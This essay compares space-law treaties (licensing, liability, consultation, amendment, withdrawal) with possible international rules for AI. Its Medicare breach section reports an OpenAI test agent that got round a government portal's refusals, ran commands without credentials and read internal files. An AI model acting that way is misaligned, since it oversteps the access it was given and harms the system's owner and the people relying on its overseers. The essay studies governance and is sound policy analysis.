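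In December 2018 Swarm settled with the FCC over its unauthorized launch. It agreed to pay $900,000, appoint a compliance director and give the FCC notice of its launches for three years (Henry, 2018, *FCC Fines Swarm $900,000 for Unauthorized Smallsat Launch*). The commissioners had insisted on a higher penalty than the one their staff first negotiated. Even so, Commissioner O'Rielly thought it "probably not significant enough to deter future behavior" and put more faith in the bad publicity (O'Rielly, 2018, *Statement of Commissioner Michael O'Rielly*). The FCC had already approved Swarm's next three satellites in September, before the settlement.

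The FCC fined Swarm only after the satellites were in orbit, when a fine could not bring them back. Swarm's chief executive said that the US Air Force and a private tracking company had followed them consistently, so the danger may have been smaller than the FCC feared. Still, the United States was responsible under Article VI for a flight that the FCC had refused to allow. The most useful result may have been Spaceflight's decision to check its customers' licences in future, because a check before launch can keep an illegal satellite from reaching orbit.

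### Choosing a lenient state

Swarm broke its own country's rules, but a more careful company could look for a country with looser ones, because Article VI does not specify how strict a licence must be or how closely a state must supervise. It also does not define "national activities" or specify which state is the "appropriate" one to authorise them. The 1963 declaration gave that job to "the State concerned", which pointed more clearly to a state responsible for the activity.

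Von der Dunk describes three ways in which lawyers have filled the gap. Suppose a company from Luxembourg buys an American satellite in orbit and controls it from a ground station in Chile. Lawyers who go by the company's nationality would hold Luxembourg responsible. Those who go by the launch would hold the United States responsible, although the American seller no longer has any role. A third group would hold any state responsible that has legal power over the activity. That could include Luxembourg through the company, Chile through the ground station, and the United States if the satellite is still on its registry.

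The third approach seems the most sensible because it matches responsibility with the ability to control, but each of the three states can leave the work to the others. States have written their own laws, which differ widely in scope. British law even covered procuring a launch, and critics complained that a bank financing a satellite might need a licence.

There is little direct evidence that companies move to avoid supervision. ARRL's *IEEE SPECTRUM Report* (2018) repeated a magazine's claim that satellite makers were going abroad because of confusion and erratic enforcement at the FCC. That complaint is as much about unpredictability as about strictness. But governments may loosen their rules before any company leaves. The FCC presented Part 100 as a way to keep the United States the best place for the industry to build, operate and license its systems.

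Two things limit this competition. A state that may have to pay for its companies' accidents has a reason to be careful about what it licenses. Large markets can also impose their own conditions on foreign operators. Under Part 100, foreign operators that serve American customers must share data on their satellites' positions, and their applications do not get the presumption of approval. Control over market access gives a country strong influence over a communications company, but would give it little over a lunar mine that sold fuel only to spacecraft from the mine's home country.

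### Applying the rule to hackers

In the Lieber Institute's *Time to Treat Hackers Like Satellites* (2025), Samuel White, a researcher at the National University of Singapore, argues for extending the space rules to cyber operations. Governments often tolerate ransomware gangs and "patriotic" hackers on their territory, then deny any connection when an attack does damage abroad. White would make a state responsible for harmful operations launched from its territory, whether by officials or private people. An injured state would no longer have to prove that the attackers worked for the government.

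White accepts that responsibility is hard to establish even in space, because causes and fault can be difficult to prove after a collision. He notes that the experts behind the Woomera Manual, a guide to the law on military space operations, are more cautious than he is about holding states responsible for private actors. He concedes that cyberspace has more of these grey areas.

A hacker in one country can attack through hijacked computers in several others, so investigators would still have to trace the attack to its origin, whereas rockets leave from known sites. Criminals also don't apply for licences, so a state would have nothing to authorise. White hopes to avoid the argument over whether a state took reasonable care, but he would still ask whether it had made "real efforts" to prevent attacks, which is much the same question.

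### An Article VI for AI

An Article VI for AI would make the state that hosts a developer responsible to other states for what the developer does, even if officials knew nothing about it. The state would have to require developers to get permission before some defined step and supervise them afterwards. The rule would suit frontier developers better than hackers, because frontier developers are few, well known and dependent on large data centres.

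Choosing which step to license is harder for AI than for space, where a launch comes before almost every danger. A government could require permission to begin a large training run, to use the model inside the company, or to release it to the public. Licensing only the release would let a company use a dangerous model internally for months. If the government licensed only the training run, officials would have to decide before anybody knew what the model could do. A workable system would probably need a fairly easy permit for training and a stricter one, based on tests of the finished model, before the company used it for anything important.

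Continuing supervision is practical while a model runs on computers that the developer controls. Officials could repeat their tests, require reports of incidents and order the company to switch the model off. But if the developer published the weights, the state would still be responsible for the model and could no longer supervise it. Governments that took the duty seriously would be reluctant to let developers publish the weights of the most capable models.

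An AI agreement should also specify which state is the "appropriate" one to supervise a company. The space treaty left this open. A developer may have its headquarters in the United States and train its models in a data centre in another country, and each state might assume that the other was supervising it. The state with the headquarters could issue the licence, since it has the most power over the company's managers, while the state with the data centre could be required to report large training runs.

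An AI treaty could set minimum standards for licences, so that developers would gain less by moving to a lenient country. Restricting market access would be less effective than it is for satellites, because a developer can gain a great deal from a model it never sells. It would be better to enforce licensing through the companies that rent out computing power. They could refuse to start a large training run until the customer showed a licence, much as the launch broker Spaceflight began checking licences after Swarm's unlicensed satellites were launched.

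### How existing AI rules compare

By late 2026 the European Union had the strongest supervisory powers of the Western governments. Under its AI Act, developers that put general-purpose models on the EU market must document them, and those with the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, test models itself and order a company to restrict or withdraw one. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more. Developers do not need the Commission's approval before release, so the Act provides for supervision but not authorisation. The Commission's powers also depend on companies using the European market. Most of the companies concerned are American, and the EU's rules would not discharge the United States' duty as their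 host.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to a state office. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. This is light supervision rather than authorisation, since the company writes its own framework and the state mainly checks that the company publishes and follows it.

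Illinois has also passed a law on frontier developers, and it appears to go somewhat further by bringing in outside auditors. Audits count as supervision under Article VI only if officials can act on the findings. The federal government would be internationally responsible for every American developer, so it could rely on such state laws only if they covered all of them.

The White House accord of September 2026 provides neither authorisation nor supervision. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump said that he would name someone to oversee it. But the accord is voluntary, so a company that ignored it would break no law and could carry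 on without anyone's permission. The Space Commerce Certification is also voluntary, but a space company that skips it still needs an FCC licence for its radio. To meet an Article VI for AI, Congress would have to make the audits compulsory and give a federal agency the power to refuse or halt a training run or a release.

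## Liability for damage

Article VI makes a state supervise its companies. Article VII makes certain states pay when a space object causes damage to another country or its people, however well they supervised it. Its single sentence does not define damage, mention fault or provide a way to make a claim. The Liability Convention of 1972 does all three.

### Who is a launching state

A state becomes a launching state if it launches an object, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. Failed launches count too. The term "space object" covers the rocket and every component, so the same rules apply to a falling fuel tank as to a falling satellite.

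In 2018, for example, an Indian rocket carried the Swarm satellites from Indian soil, so India became a launching state for objects that the American regulator had refused to allow. The United States was probably a launching state too, because an American company had bought the launch, although lawyers disagree about whether a private purchase counts as procurement by the state. If a piece had fallen on a house in Kenya, Kenya could have claimed full compensation from either government. If India had paid, it could then have asked the United States to contribute. Launch partners may agree beforehand on how to divide such costs, but their agreement does not limit what the victim can claim from each of them.

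A launching state keeps that status even if the object is sold. If a company in Luxembourg buys an American satellite in orbit, the United States stays liable for it under the Convention and Luxembourg does not become liable, even though its company now controls the satellite. The launching state would have to protect itself by contract.

### When fault matters

The Convention applies absolute liability (a duty to pay whether or not anyone was at fault) on the ground and fault liability in space.

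| Who or what suffers the damage | Rule |
|---|---|
| People and property on the Earth's surface, and aircraft in flight | Absolute liability |
| Another state's space object, or people and property on board | Fault liability |
| People on the ground in a third country, after two space objects collide | Absolute liability for both launching states, jointly |
| Nationals of the launching state, and foreigners taking part in the launch | The Convention does not apply |

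Satellite operators have accepted the risk of spaceflight and can sometimes avoid a collision, whereas people on the ground have not chosen to take part and can do little to protect themselves.

A launching state can reduce what it owes for damage on the ground only by proving that the victim's side was grossly negligent or intended to cause damage. It cannot use this defence if its own activity broke international law. The Convention does not define fault.

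"Damage" means death, injury or other impairment of health, and lost or damaged property. The definition does not mention the environment or purely financial losses, and lawyers disagree about how far it covers indirect harm. Compensation has to restore victims to the condition they would have been in without the damage, and it has no upper limit.

### How registration identifies a state

A victim needs to know whose object fell. Under Article VIII, a state keeps jurisdiction over the objects on its registry and can ask for their return if they land abroad, provided it supplies identifying data. The 1975 Registration Convention requires its parties to keep a registry. When several states take part in a launch, they must choose one to register the object. The registering state gives the UN the object's number, basic orbit and "general function", along with the date and place of launch, for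 a register that anyone may consult.

The duty to register is loose in places. A state need only report "as soon as practicable", and it can describe a satellite's general function vaguely enough to hide that it is a spy satellite. Most fragments of debris carry no readable registration number, so the Convention asks states with tracking equipment to help a victim identify an object as far as they can. Liability does not depend on registration, so a launching state that never registered its satellite would still have to pay for the damage it caused.

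### From a diplomatic note to a claims commission

The victim's government, rather than the victim, presents a claim under the Convention to the launching state through diplomatic channels, normally within a year of the damage or of learning who was responsible. If that government does not act, the state where the damage happened may claim instead, and after that the state where the victim permanently lives. Nobody has to sue in the launching state's courts first, but a victim may choose to. While that case continues, a government cannot press a claim under the Convention for the same damage.

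If the two governments have not settled within a year after the claimant submits its documents, either can demand a claims commission. The Convention offers no general court as an alternative. Each government appoints one member, and they choose the chair together. If they cannot agree on a chair, either may ask the UN Secretary-General to appoint one. If one side refuses to appoint its member, the chair decides alone. A launching state therefore cannot stop the case by staying away, but it can still refuse to pay, because the award is binding only if both sides have agreed to be bound. Otherwise it is a recommendation that they must consider in good faith. The commission must publish its award, which gives a reluctant government some reason to comply.

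### Cosmos 954

Cosmos 954 was a Soviet naval surveillance satellite powered by a small nuclear reactor. It was meant to push the reactor into a higher orbit at the end of the mission, but the manoeuvre failed. On 24 January 1978 the satellite broke up over north-western Canada and scattered radioactive debris across a huge, thinly populated area, mostly in the Northwest Territories.

American radars had tracked the satellite down, so there was no doubt whose it was. The Soviet Union offered to send specialists, but Canada declined and asked for information about the reactor instead. Canadian and American teams then searched from the air with radiation detectors and on foot in the Arctic winter. The search, called Operation Morning Light, ran in stages until October. The teams recovered about 65 kilograms of material, nearly all of it radioactive. Some pieces could have killed a person who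 stayed close for a few hours, but nobody is known to have been hurt.

The search cost Canada about C$14 million. In January 1979, one day before the anniversary of the crash, Canada claimed C$6,041,174.70 from the Soviet Union. It left out expenses it would have had anyway, such as the regular pay of soldiers who took part. Canada based the claim on the Liability Convention, which both countries had joined, and on general principles of international law.

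Canada had difficulty showing "damage" because no one was injured and no buildings were wrecked. It argued that radioactive debris had made part of its territory unfit for use, and that this was damage to property. The Soviet Union could have answered that Canada spent the money on preventing harm, since the searchers removed the debris before it injured anyone.

No tribunal ever ruled on these arguments. Canada could have asked for a claims commission by 1981 but chose to keep negotiating. In a protocol signed on 2 April that year, the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million, about half the claim and a fifth of the total cost, and Canada accepted it as a final settlement. The protocol contained no mention of the Liability Convention and no admission of liability. The settlement therefore left open whether contamination is damage to property, whether a state can recover the cost of a search,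 and which expenses count.

Even so, the case is fairly good evidence for absolute liability. Canada did not have to find out why the reactor had failed to separate, which would have required Soviet engineering records during the Cold War, and the Soviet Union paid a neighbour of its main rival. But C$3 million was a trivial sum for a superpower, so the case provides little evidence of how a state would respond to a very large claim.

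### The collision of 2009

On 10 February 2009, Iridium 33, a working American communications satellite, collided with Cosmos 2251, a Russian military satellite that had not worked for years. The collision happened almost 800 kilometres above Siberia, at more than 11 kilometres a second, and produced about 2,000 pieces of debris large enough to track.

Because the damage happened in space, either government would have had to prove fault. Russia could have argued that its satellite could not manoeuvre, while Iridium's could have moved out of the way. Iridium could have replied that it received hundreds of close-approach warnings a week, most too imprecise to act on. One public forecast predicted that the two satellites would pass more than 500 metres apart, and this was not the closest pass predicted for Iridium's fleet that day. The United States might have argued that Russia should not have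 left a dead satellite in a busy orbit, but no binding rule required Russia to remove it. The UN guidelines on debris were voluntary and dated from 2007, long after the satellite's launch.

A Russian rocket had carried Iridium 33 into orbit from Kazakhstan, so Russia was a launching state for both satellites. The Convention's rule on collisions covers damage by one launching state's object to another's, and it is not obvious how to apply it when the two objects share a launching state.

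Neither government presented a claim over the collision. The facts were unusually clear, since sensors had tracked both satellites and the time and place were known, but there was no agreed standard of care for judging either operator. In his Lieber Institute article on hackers, White groups Cosmos 954 with this collision as a hard case, but Canada did not need to show fault for the damage from Cosmos 954.

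Canada's claim is generally regarded as the only formal use of the Liability Convention in more than fifty years. The lack of other claims does not show that the rules fail, because falling debris has seldom done serious damage and governments can settle small cases quietly. But no claims commission has ever sat, and lawyers have only one settlement to work from.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing an unreleased model as an agent, a system that carries out a multi-step task by itself. ABC Color's *OpenAI dice que su respuesta ante la infiltración en la sanidad australiana* (2026) describes the task as finding data on public spending on medicines for skin diseases in communities in the Australian state of Victoria. The agent tried a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's public health insurance, Medicare.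 The portal refused some of the agent's requests, and the agent got around the refusals.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in New York on 23 September. He said the agent had opened "both public and non-public files", according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). According to the Prime Minister of Australia's official transcript, *Press conference* (2026), no personal information was believed to have been accessed and there was no sign of a wider compromise of the agency's network.

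Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The breach happened before dawn on 19 June in Australia, still 18 June in the United States. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after a review of "billions" of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September the company emailed an address for public tip-offs, and nobody at Services Australia looked at the email until the following afternoon. In it, OpenAI explained that the model had made the server carry out instructions without an account or password. The model had read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file.

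The space treaties do not apply to any of this. But suppose Australia and the United States belonged to an AI agreement that copied the 1972 rules.

#### Which state would answer

Under the 1972 rules, Australia would have sent its claim to a government, but Albanese took the matter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Albanese promised "legal consequences" but declined to say whether he had raised the matter with President Trump, whom he had met the evening before (MyJoyOnline's *OpenAI agent 'infiltrated' Australian government website, PM says*).

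If the model was running in an American data centre, the United States would be liable, as the equivalent of the state from whose territory or facility an object is launched. If OpenAI had rented computers in Norway, Norway would be in India's position in the Swarm case, and Australia could claim the full amount from it. The United States would not be liable unless the agreement also covered the developer's home state. The space treaties work without that test because nearly every launch involves territory or equipment that a state controls closely. An AI agreement would need it because a developer can move its computing to another country without moving its staff.

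#### Whether fault would matter

The portal's servers were on the Earth's surface and Australia had no part in the experiment, so the closest rule is absolute liability. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that the breach was accidental and "not super sophisticated" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*), but neither point would be a defence under that rule.

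Under a fault rule, Australia could point out that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models and that nobody stopped it at the time. OpenAI could answer that no one had agreed what precautions such a test requires, a problem that also arose in 2009. The delay in reporting would embarrass the company but might not strengthen the claim unless Australia showed that earlier notice would have reduced the harm.

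The United States might blame Australia. The portal was an old system, and Albanese said that investigators would ask why the government had failed to detect the breach (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026). But only gross negligence would reduce the payment, and running an outdated statistics website probably doesn't qualify.

Fault liability would suit AI accidents in which each party chose to take the risk, much as two satellite operators do. An example would be two companies that both lost money because their trading agents reacted to each other.

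#### Whether exposed data is "damage"

The claim would probably fail here. Nobody died or fell ill, and the agent copied information but left the originals in place. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The test file altered the server, but a small extra file hardly counts as damage to property.

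Australia could best argue, as Canada did about contaminated land, that a server an intruder has entered is unfit for use until someone has checked it, and that checking costs money. The cost would be higher if the model accessed credentials, the passwords and keys that open other systems, because the agency would have had to replace them. OpenAI's first notice reported no evidence of such access, but ABC Color's later account lists credentials among the things the model consulted.

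Canada's method of counting would keep the sum small. Australia could claim the cost of the forensic investigation, which it would not otherwise have needed. It could not easily claim the cost of moving the portal's data to a newer government platform, because the weakness existed before the agent found it. The United States could also argue that the Canadian case does not apply at all, because that case involved radioactive metal physically lying on the ground.

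The result would be much the same if the agent had copied millions of patients' records. The 1972 definition covers injury and loss of property but not loss of privacy, so it would apply only if a victim became ill from the distress or lost money to a thief who used the data. An AI agreement that borrowed the definition unchanged would not cover some of the most likely harms.

#### If the agent had destroyed equipment

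If one of the agent's commands had ruined the server's storage drives, that would clearly be damage to property. Australia would have to show that the command destroyed the drives, but not that OpenAI had been careless. The United States would owe the cost of new drives and, on a generous reading, the cost of restoring the service. Australia learned who was responsible in September 2026 and would have about a year from then to present its claim. If talks then failed for another year, Australia could ask for a commission, but the United States could reject the commission's award unless it had agreed to be bound.

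Deleted data would be harder to classify. If the agent had erased the only copy of a database but left the drives working, Australia would have lost something valuable, but legal systems differ on whether data is property. The drafters of an AI agreement could settle this by defining damage to include lost data and the cost of restoring systems.

### What the liability rules would add

Australia already had other options, including criminal law. Its taskforce was to consider whether anyone had committed a crime, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told Cyprus Mail that governments should consider enforcing their existing laws against computer intrusion before writing new ones. This approach is sensible where a person meant to break in, but less promising where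 a model did something its developer had not intended, because these crimes usually require intent or at least recklessness.

The 1972 rule, which makes a state liable to another state without proof of fault, would fill that gap. The victim's government could claim compensation without understanding how the model worked or obtaining the developer's internal messages. The host government would also have a financial reason to supervise its developers.

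Joint liability might be even more useful for AI than it is for space. A customer in Brazil might use an American company's model in an Irish data centre and cause an accident in Australia. If the space rules applied, Australia could claim full compensation from any one of the three governments and leave them to divide the cost. Ireland would resist paying in full for a model it only hosted. The Liability Convention lets the partners agree on shares beforehand, and Ireland could refuse to host developers whose governments would not sign such an agreement.

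Compensation is a limited remedy, however, because it comes after the damage, and no government could pay for the worst disasters that people fear from AI.

### Why AI harm is harder to trace

Cosmos 954 was a single object that belonged to one state and was tracked from orbit to the ground, while the Medicare agent was one run among billions. Australia did not notice it, and 83 days passed before OpenAI's email. If OpenAI had never searched its records, or had found the breach and not disclosed it, Australia might have had no one to send a claim to.

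A model can also run in thousands of places at the same time. Once a developer has published the weights, anyone who downloads them can alter their copy, and an investigator may not be able to tell which copy did the damage or how much of its behaviour came from the original. If an AI agreement followed the space rule that a launching state stays liable after a sale, the developer's home state would be liable indefinitely for damage done by every altered copy.

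Some AI harms also depend on a person's decision. A falling satellite damages a house directly, but a model may give a false diagnosis that a doctor acts on, or help a criminal write an attack he might have managed anyway. In such cases, the model's contribution to the harm is a matter of degree. Absolute liability removes the need to prove fault but still requires proof of cause, so it would work best for agents that act directly on computer systems, as the Medicare agent did.

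#### Logging

Governments could require developers to keep records of what their agents do. The breach came to light through OpenAI's records, and Kwon told the inquiry that the company was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 for other breaches, according to The Straits Times. He also supported mandatory reporting of breaches.

This approach is weak because the company whose government would have to pay also holds the evidence. The conflicting accounts of the credentials show why a victim would want to see the logs for itself. An agreement could require developers to deposit a digital fingerprint of each day's logs with a regulator, so that later changes could be detected. It could also require them to give investigators the relevant logs after an incident. These requirements would not cover someone running a published model at home.

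#### Model identification

States could also require each agent to send a signed identifier whenever it connects to another computer. The computer's owner could then look up the identifier in a register, as a victim of falling debris can look up a space object's number. With such a rule, Services Australia might have known within hours whose agent had been on its server.

Criminals would remove the identifier, but honest operators would comply, and the Medicare breach suggests that some serious accidents will involve companies willing to identify themselves. A model that got round a website's restrictions might also evade the identifier, so the developer would have to attach it in network equipment outside the model's control. The Registration Convention's duty to help with identification would be worth copying for unmarked agents. States could require cloud companies to search their records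 when another state reported an attack from the companies' machines.

#### Compulsory insurance

Insurance can ensure there is money to pay a claim. American law requires launch companies to insure against claims by third parties, up to an amount the Federal Aviation Administration sets for each launch, with a maximum of $500 million. The government can cover a further amount if Congress provides the funds. Under a similar rule for AI, insurers would pay ordinary claims, the government would cover the largest ones, and developers with poor safeguards would pay higher premiums.

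Setting those premiums would be difficult. The launch regulator can estimate where debris would fall and how many people live there, but insurers have few past AI accidents to learn from, and the models change every few months. Insurers would also dispute the cause of an accident as readily as governments would. Some countries handle a similar problem in motor insurance by making insurers pay jointly into a fund for victims of hit-and-run drivers. Frontier developers could finance a similar fund for damage clearly caused by an AI agent that nobody could identify. Careful developers would then pay for some of the harm done by careless ones, which would give them a reason to support better logs and identifiers.

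## Consultation, disputes, amendment and withdrawal

A party that thinks another is breaking the Outer Space Treaty can ask for talks or complain in public. It can't take the other party to court without that party's consent, and no treaty body will investigate. The treaty is also hard to update, so most of the newer international rules for space are voluntary.

### The duty to consult

Article IX requires parties to act in space with "due regard" to one another's interests, but the treaty does not define "due regard". A reasonable reading is that a state must consider how its plans will affect others and avoid needless harm, but need not put their interests ahead of its own.

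Article IX requires a state to consult before going ahead if it has reason to believe that its plans would cause "potentially harmful interference" with other parties' peaceful activities. This duty came out of arguments over Project West Ford, an American military experiment that put hundreds of millions of tiny copper needles into orbit in 1963 to reflect radio signals. Astronomers feared that the needles would spoil their observations.

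The state planning an activity judges for itself whether to expect interference, so it can skip consultation by claiming to expect none. Another party that disagrees "may request consultation" (American Branch of the International Law Association, 2023), but the article sets no deadline for a reply and, as the Federal Bar Association (2018) points out, no procedure for the talks. The talks don't have to end in agreement, so a state could hold one meeting and launch the next day. The other party also has to know about the plan before it can request consultation, and governments seldom announce weapons tests.

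### What states have to tell each other

Under Article XI, parties agree to inform the UN Secretary-General, the public and scientists of the "nature, conduct, locations and results" of their activities in space, but only "to the greatest extent feasible and practicable". A government can decide that it is not practicable to reveal what a military satellite does. The article sets no timetable, so a report after the event may be enough.

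The gaps are clearest when one satellite approaches another, which it may do to repair, inspect or attack it. In *Space security governance*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, Raju (2026) finds no explicit duty to announce such an approach or to keep a distance. In January 2025 China launched a spacecraft to test refuelling in orbit but released little other information about it. When it manoeuvred in June and November, American experts could only speculate about its purpose. In March 2025 US officials said that five other Chinese spacecraft were practising "dogfighting", but Raju sees no evidence of preparation for combat in those manoeuvres.

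Two states can agree on more precise terms. After a dispute over Chinese rocket debris in Philippine waters, China and the Philippines agreed in January 2023 to set up a launch notification system. Debris kept falling there, and in August 2025 the Philippine government was still asking for better warning of where it would land.

### Complaints outside the treaty

Protest is the most common response. In May 2025 China and Russia jointly condemned the American Golden Dome project for turning space into "an arena for armed confrontation". The protest did not stop the programme, but protests have some legal value because silence can look like consent, as it did after Sputnik.

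The UN Security Council can order a state to stop an activity that the Council finds to be a threat to peace. But the United States, Russia and China can each veto its resolutions, as Russia did in 2024 with a draft resolution against placing nuclear weapons in orbit.

The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if both states accept its jurisdiction, and none of the three leading space powers now does so in general. The Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague has offered special rules for space disputes since 2011, but these also require both sides' consent. The Liability Convention's claims commissions deal only with damage.

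Article III of the treaty invokes the UN Charter, which obliges states to settle disputes peacefully. The Federal Bar Association considers this insufficient because the article only implies that states should use the Charter's methods for settling disputes.

### The anti-satellite tests of 2007 and 2021

On 11 January 2007 China used a missile to destroy Fengyun-1C, one of its own old weather satellites, about 860 kilometres up. The collision produced more than 3,000 pieces of debris large enough to track, many of which will stay in orbit for decades. China had not consulted other governments. It confirmed the test 12 days later, after reports in the American press, and said the test threatened no country. The United States, Japan, Australia, Canada and Britain were among those that protested.

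On 15 November 2021 Russia destroyed Cosmos 1408, a dead Soviet satellite about 480 kilometres up, without consulting anyone. The test created more than 1,500 trackable pieces of debris, and the seven people on the International Space Station, two of them Russian, had to shelter in their docked spacecraft. The US Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, called the test reckless, and several American allies condemned it. Russia's defence ministry replied that the debris posed no danger.

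There is a good case that both tests broke Article IX. Any space agency could have predicted that the debris would cross the orbits of working satellites, so both governments had "reason to believe" that it might interfere with those satellites. The case against Russia is stronger because a crew had to take shelter. China and Russia could have answered that the risk to any one satellite was small and that the United States had destroyed a satellite of its own in 1985 without holding consultations.

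The article also requires states to avoid "harmful contamination", but that clause is less useful against a weapons test because it covers only the study and exploration of space.

No government is known to have formally asked for consultations under Article IX over either test. Other governments learned of the tests too late to consult beforehand. The major military powers may also have wanted to avoid setting a strict precedent. In February 2008, 13 months after the Chinese test, the United States shot down a failed spy satellite. It told other governments in advance but said that Article IX did not require it to consult them. It hit the satellite at about 250 kilometres, low enough for most of the debris to burn up within weeks. Even so, its legal position would have been more awkward if it had accused China of a breach the year before.

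The Russian test did lead to a new political commitment. In April 2022 the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles, and more than 30 states later made the same promise. That December the UN General Assembly called on all states to make that promise, by 155 votes to 9. China and Russia voted against the resolution, which is not binding.

### Amendment, and how rules have grown without it

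Under Article XV any party may propose an amendment. It takes effect when a majority (60 of the 118 parties) have accepted it, but only for those that accept. This protects states from rules they don't want, but 60 states could adopt a ban on destructive anti-satellite tests that binds no country able to carry one out.

The parties have never amended the treaty. Sandler (2025), in *Governing Outer Space*, a paper for Harvard's Belfer Center, attributes this to their conflicting priorities. They variously want a right to mine the Moon, a share of the proceeds, arms control and safety zones, so any attempt at amendment tends to become a search for a single deal that covers them all. The Space Review's *Why the vagueness of the Outer Space Treaty* argues that powerful states chose loose terms so that they could later interpret them to suit their interests. That explanation fits the bargaining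 over Article XI, but it fits less well where the drafters had little idea what the technology would be able to do.

States have turned to voluntary guidelines instead. In June 2007, five months after the Chinese test, COPUOS endorsed seven guidelines on space debris. One advises states not to destroy satellites deliberately if this would create long-lived debris, and to carry out any destruction they think necessary at a low altitude. China and Russia joined the consensus. In 2019 COPUOS adopted another 21 guidelines on the long-term sustainability of space activities, which cover matters such as sharing data on orbits.

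Governments can make guidelines compulsory for companies by writing them into licences. The accepted international practice was long to remove a satellite from low orbit within 25 years of its mission ending. In 2022 the FCC shortened this to five years for the satellites it licenses, and an American operator that ignores the limit risks a penalty.

Nothing similar applies to governments. Officials from several national space agencies told Sandler that they weigh the advantages and disadvantages when deciding how far to follow the 2019 guidelines. Such guidelines will probably work well where compliance demands little and badly where a state has strong reasons to violate them, as in a weapons test. A country that imposes strict rules on its own companies may also put them at a disadvantage, while their satellites must still avoid everyone else's debris. After a collision, a victim can cite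 the guidelines as evidence of what a careful operator would have done, but the other side can answer that it was never required to follow them.

### Withdrawal

Article XVI lets a party withdraw by giving written notice, without having to state a reason. The withdrawal takes effect a year later. No party has ever withdrawn.

Some Americans think the United States should withdraw from the Outer Space Treaty. Jakhu and Freeland (2018), in *A Vital Artery or a Stent Needing Replacement?*, cite a 2007 article that made the case. In *Trump's space order shows why the Outer Space Treaty must go* (2026), an opinion column for Blaze Media, Lintaro Donovan argues that the treaty no longer restrains America's rivals, and that leaving would let the United States claim territory on the Moon, lease it to mining companies and develop weapons to defend it. The United States has not given notice of withdrawal.

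Donovan expects little legal difficulty at home. He cites *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), in which the Supreme Court refused to stop President Carter from ending a defence treaty with Taiwan. But only four of the nine justices held that the matter was a political question unsuited to the courts. Lawfare's *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?* (2026) treats as unresolved whether a president can end a Senate-approved treaty alone. In practice, the courts have not stopped recent presidents from doing so. On 7 January 2026 the Trump administration announced that the United States was leaving more than 60 international agreements and organisations, including the UN climate convention.

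Withdrawal would not free the United States to claim the Moon if non-appropriation is also customary law, as many lawyers think. But Jakhu and Freeland, who share that view, expect custom to be hard to prove once a major space power has abandoned the treaty. Perry (2017) argues in *The Customary Status of the Outer Space Treaty* that state practice has not turned the whole treaty into custom, so a state that left could escape some of its rules. Other countries could refuse to recognise an American title to lunar land in any case, which would make the land harder to sell or borrow against.

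The military argument for leaving is even weaker. Donovan admits that rivals might follow the United States out of the treaty. If Russia left, it would no longer have a treaty duty to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit. The United States operates most of the world's working satellites, so it would have the most to lose if Russia used such a weapon.

### Sandler's conference of the parties

Sandler proposes making the treaty less rigid by giving it a conference of the parties, which many environmental treaties have, including the UN climate convention.

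To create the conference, a party would first propose a new Article XVIII under the amendment procedure. Under Sandler's draft, every party would have a seat at the conference, which would meet regularly, supported by a secretariat and technical groups. The conference would adopt standards and guidelines by consensus, but it could not amend the treaty or add to the parties' obligations. The article would take effect once a majority of parties had accepted it, though Sandler thinks all parties would eventually have to join for consensus to work.

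The conference would start with subjects on which states largely agree. It could decide, for example, that "due regard" requires operators to follow the 2019 guidelines, or that Article XI requires almost immediate notice of a major manoeuvre. It could also define the standard of care that was missing when an American and a Russian satellite collided in 2009. Once delegates had worked together for some years, they could move on to mining, safety zones and weapons.

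These decisions would get their legal force from the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement on how treaties work, which requires anyone interpreting a treaty to take into account later agreements between the parties about its meaning. In 2025 the International Court of Justice indicated that decisions of the climate conference can count as such agreements. Sandler accepts that COPUOS could in principle also produce them. But states regard its texts as recommendations, and its members are not the same as the treaty's parties.

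Sandler himself raises several objections. Consensus would give a veto to every party, including many with no space programme. A few states kept the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference from adopting a binding agreement. A space conference could also become a closed circle of officials and experts, with little room for the companies that now do much of the work in orbit. And governments have lost enthusiasm for multilateral bodies. Sandler replies that space rules should be easier to agree on than climate rules, because cutting emissions means rebuilding whole economies, while traffic rules require little sacrifice. This is convincing for debris, but not for weapons or lunar ice, where a clear rule could require a state to give up something it wants.

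Sandler's plan requires an amendment to the treaty, which he considers unrealistic. If only 60 states accepted the amendment, their decisions would not be an agreement among all the parties, and the other 58 could ignore them. He also says the conference could make binding law, but his draft denies it the power to add obligations, so a state could argue that a detailed debris rule was a new duty disguised as an interpretation.

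NSI's *Governing in a Crowded Space* describes an alternative raised by Paul Meyer, a former Canadian diplomat, for an optional protocol that would set up annual meetings. The protocol would leave the 1967 text unchanged, but it too would bind only the states that joined. Either plan would take time. In February 2026, Sandler put the chances of a conference within a year at "vanishingly slim" in the Harvard Gazette's *Updating Cold War-era Outer Space Treaty long overdue. But big hurdles loom*.

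### The Antarctic Treaty's meetings

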